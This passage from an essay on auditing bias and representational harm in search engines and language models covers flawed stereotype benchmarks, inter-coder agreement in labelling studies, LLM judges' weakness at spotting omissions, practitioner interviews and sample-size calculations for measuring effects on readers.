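Typos explain few of the failures. For example, one test checks whether a model prefers "The mother was caring" to "The mother was mean". Most people would too, and this preference doesn't show whether the model associates caring more with mothers than with fathers, which is the stereotype that matters.

The percentages may make the benchmarks look less useful than they are, since a flawed test can still carry some information, and random flaws might average out over hundreds of tests. But adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct a consistent flaw, such as StereoSet's use of country names in most of its tests for racial stereotypes.

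### Choosing queries and collecting results

Auditors' queries can differ from those people type, and auditors drop some because the results are hard to use. Kay and colleagues left out jobs with separate names for men and women, such as tailor and seamstress. They also dropped "hairdresser", because many of the pictures included a client and they couldn't tell which gender label belonged to whom. They could have asked coders to identify the hairdresser, but a coder who thinks of hairdressers as women might have picked the woman. Dropping the job avoided this bias, but it means their audit doesn't cover one of the more strongly gendered jobs.

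Search results also vary by time, place and user. In their 2024 audit, Guilbeault and colleagues used fresh Google accounts in New York and repeated the searches from five other cities around the world, so the findings are unlikely to be peculiar to New York. But a fresh account has no search history, so regular users may see different results.

Reliability is hard to judge because search engines change. The correlation of 0.60 between Vlasceanu and Amodio's August and November results could mean that their measure was noisy or that Google's results had changed. Auditors could find out which by repeating each search several times on the same day. If those results differed as much as the ones from August and November, noise would be the better explanation. Written answers vary even when the system hasn't changed, so *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had models summarise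 each set of opinions three times for people to rate.

### Labelling the people in the pictures

Labelling gender looks like the easy part of an audit. In Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 study, three coders labelled each face, and all three agreed for 91% of the images. But some agreement happens by chance, so researchers also report a corrected score:

corrected score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

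The score in this study was 0.48, which is hard to reconcile with the 91%. When three coders agree, all three pairs of coders agree, and when they split two to one, one pair in three does. Observed agreement between pairs was therefore

0.91 + 0.09 × ⅓ = 0.94

With two labels, the version of the score that they used (Gwet's AC1) puts chance agreement at 0.5 at most. The corrected score should then be at least

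(0.94 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.88

A score of 0.48 would instead correspond to unanimous agreement on only about 61% of the images. The article calls the score satisfactory and doesn't explain the gap in its main text. The two figures may describe different sets of labels, for example if one includes labels that the researchers later replaced.

The difference matters because the gap between Google's images and the workforce was only 3.5 percentage points. If coders disagreed about 9% of faces, labelling errors could explain the whole gap only if the majority mistook women for men in a net 39% of the disputed faces, which is implausible. If they disagreed about 39% of faces, a net error of 9% would be enough. It is somewhat reassuring that the findings held when Guilbeault and colleagues allowed for differences in agreement. They also replicated the findings with pictures of celebrities whose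 own stated gender was known.

The coders could also choose "non-binary", and did so in 2% of their judgements. Guilbeault and colleagues excluded these and collected new labels until every face had three that said male or female. Since each face had three labels, up to about 6% of faces may have received at least one "non-binary" label. The final data therefore can't show whether Google under-represents people who look neither clearly male nor clearly female. The researchers were studying perceived gender, not how the people in the pictures identify, but some viewers evidently perceived something other than male or female.

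High agreement doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. If all three coders assume that firefighters are men, they will agree that a dark silhouette in a helmet is a man, even when it is a woman. Averaging over more coders won't remove an error they share. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar example from dating sites, where men exaggerate their height more than women do, so any comparison of men's and women's stated heights will be wrong however many profiles it includes.

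Kay and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping "firefighter", because most coders agreed on a label for only 64% of its images, below the study's 80% cutoff. This made their count more trustworthy. But if most viewers see the silhouettes as men, the page they left out may still strengthen the association between men and firefighting.

Race is harder to label because its categories differ between countries and change over time. Jacobs and Wallach recommend asking people how they identify and warn that inferring their race or gender is likely to cause harm, even when researchers take care. But auditors can rarely ask the people who appear in search results.

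Religion and disability are often invisible. An auditor who counts Muslims by looking for headscarves will miss all the men and many of the women, and will conclude that Muslims are rarer and more alike than they are. Counting disabled people by looking for wheelchairs leads to the same errors.

Groups with combined identities are harder to study because fewer of their members appear in a sample. If 20 of 100 pictures show women and 10 show Black people, we would expect only about two to show Black women, so one wrong label could change their share by half. Blodgett and colleagues found that nobody had examined whether the four benchmarks covered stereotypes about such groups, although stereotypes about Black women are common in the US.

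### Turning labels into a score

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both measure how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than its alternative, and both treat 50% as ideal. If half of the tests are about women and half are about disabled people, a model that rates the stereotype as more likely in every test about women and in none about disabled people scores 50% and looks unbiased. The score also doesn't show whether the model would ever write either sentence, and it gives a slur the same weight as a trivial remark.

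Whether an audit finds a problem can depend on the metric it uses. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compares three models' answers in Bengali and English. Counts of omitted critical information showed no difference between the languages, but measures of how fully the answers covered the necessary information showed that two of the models did clearly worse in Bengali. Omission counts miss cases where an answer mentions a point without explaining it properly.

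Even a valid score needs interpreting. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. One of them, a researcher at a non-profit, asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues suggest that designers publish the scores of known datasets for comparison. A company could then see whether its score is unusual, but not whether it is acceptable, since every system might do badly.

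### Why companies often don't use published tests

The 12 practitioners evaluated search engines, chatbots and other systems built on language models, mostly at large technology companies and start-ups. Each had rejected at least one published test because they doubted its usefulness, and five said they couldn't use any. No more than two of the practitioners used the same test.

Seven of the 12 complained that tests didn't clearly define what they measured. One had tried a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many examples merely contained words such as "woman". Half were uncomfortable with public tests because a model may have seen the answers in training. All 12 had found tests too general for their own product. For example, a list of racial stereotypes may have little to do with what a workplace assistant writes.

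Some obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the tests. Several participants gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix. One organisation wanted about 30 cases that must never fail, and a large benchmark doesn't show which 30 to choose. Nobody had rejected a test for being unreliable, perhaps because they had already rejected tests for other reasons.

Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 potential participants they didn't know and interviewed one of them. They found the other interviewees through contacts, social media and referrals, and people who have had trouble with published tests may have been more willing to talk. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur at real companies, but not of how common the problems are.

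### Finding what a summary left out

Summaries are harder to audit than pictures because there is often no single correct summary to compare them with. In the earlier example of a street closure, a summary could reasonably give the objectors a sentence, a clause or just a number. Omissions are also harder to label than demeaning sentences, because a coder has to go back to the sources to find them. Corvi and colleagues consider erasure especially hard to identify for this reason.

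Auditors can detect omissions by listing in advance what a good answer must contain and then checking for each item, as *Beyond Omission* does. For a summary of views on a street closure, the list might include the worry about deliveries. But whoever writes the list decides which views matter, so the audit may overlook the same people as the summary.

Having people read thousands of summaries is expensive, so researchers often use another language model to judge them. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) cites findings that these judges favour longer answers and their own writing, overlook factual errors and show gender bias.

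The most worrying fault for audits of erasure is that models are bad at detecting what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models did poorly at spotting deletions from poems, number sequences and code changes, although simple rules could have solved the task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three Qwen2.5 models reviewed lists of answers with planted errors. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong additions but only 10% and 15% of the omissions. The largest caught 37.5% of the omissions but also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already correct. Newer models may do much better, so auditors should test a model on known omissions before relying on it as a judge.

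Suppose 100 summaries are meant to cover two neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood is missing from 30 of them. A judge that catches 15% of omissions will report four or five for each, and auditors who know that rate can correct for it. But if one neighbourhood writes in a dialect and the judge catches only 5% of its omissions, the audit will report only one or two for that neighbourhood, which will then appear to be better represented than the other. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these judges, treats such systematic errors as a problem of validity and random errors as a problem of reliability.

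Language models' ratings of summaries also correlate only weakly with people's ratings. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had 4,500 people write an opinion and then rate a summary on the same question. General-purpose models' ratings of the same summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's on any of the four qualities tested, including how well the summary represented the person's opinion. A smaller model, which the researchers trained and then used to measure the gaps for minority opinions, reached about 0.48 on average. They also meant it to rank summarising models, and on representativeness, its ranking of five models had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking. A random order would do at least as well about one time in six.

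The human ratings are also limited because the raters were not the people whose opinions the models had summarised. A rater who felt unrepresented may have held a view that the summary left out, or one that nobody in the original group held.

### What users notice

In a participatory audit, people who use a system or are affected by it judge it by their own standards. In the workshops that Rezk and colleagues held in late 2025, participants looked at the reranker's results for "famous doctor", which had a perfect score for relevance. One group's notes read, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." Participants also worried about seeing Western sources in search after search, a pattern that a score for a single query can't show.

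When the researchers added filters and a button that evened out the results, one participant compared filtering to putting tape over a problem that began much earlier. Participants wanted to know which documents the engine drew on and wanted a way to report bad results. Another participant said "you have to know what 100 looks like" to judge whether 20 is a lot, which is the problem of choosing a baseline.

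A relevance score isn't meant to detect that most of the doctors are men, so the contrast with metrics is less striking than it seems. A simple count of men and women would have detected it. Earlier in each workshop, the researchers had also shown a search for "chemist" whose results lacked diversity, so participants knew what to look for. Rezk and colleagues say that future audits should include marginalised communities missing from their sample. People from those communities might notice other things, such as an outdated name for their group. Because 21 people are too few to establish how often a problem occurs, the workshops were probably most useful for suggesting what to measure.

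### Measuring outputs or effects on people

Measuring outputs is useful because it takes few resources, engineers can repeat it after every update, and it examines something the company can change. Some results pages, such as those Noble documented, are also objectionable whatever their effects, so it would be a mistake to wait for evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

The argument for measuring effects on readers is that output scores are little guide to those effects unless someone has shown that the scores predict them. Wang and colleagues found that mistakes that fitted a stereotype hardly changed beliefs but did upset people, especially women. An audit that only counted the mistakes would not have found either result.

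Effects are much more expensive to detect. Suppose women hold half the jobs in an occupation but make up 45% of the people in the pictures. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor needs about 800 pictures. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, a gap of this size would move people's estimates by about 0.35 points. If estimates typically vary by 20 points from person to person, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

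15.7 × (20 ÷ 0.35)² ≈ 51,000

Asking everyone for an estimate beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, but each group would still need about 18,000 if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8.

Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 study combined an audit with an experiment, but the experiment compared pictures with text in a single session. A study that tested whether output scores predict effects on people could work like this:

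1. Researchers audit a search engine to find the jobs for which women's share of the pictures is furthest below their share of the workforce. They score each page in several ways, such as by women's share, their exposure and how professional they look.
2. They recruit people who are likely to look up these jobs, such as students choosing a course, and install a browser extension that records the results each person sees.
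3. For a randomly chosen half, the extension changes the pictures to match the workforce. The other half see the usual results.
4. Everyone answers questions about who does these jobs, whether they would feel they belonged in them and whether they plan to apply, mixed with questions on other subjects. They answer before the study, after six months, and again six months after the extension stops working.
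5. The researchers check which of the output scores best predicts the changes in people's answers.

In Pew's 2018 audit, the ten jobs with the largest shortfalls were 33 points short on average. If gaps of that size still exist, correcting them should move estimates by about 2.3 points, and a study with about 1,200 people in each group could detect that change. The study would need more people if many participants dropped out or rarely looked up the jobs. It could also test written answers by showing half the participants "most pilots are men" and the other half the actual percentage. If a score predicted none of the changes, auditors could still use it to describe a page, but they would have no evidence that it measured harm to readers.
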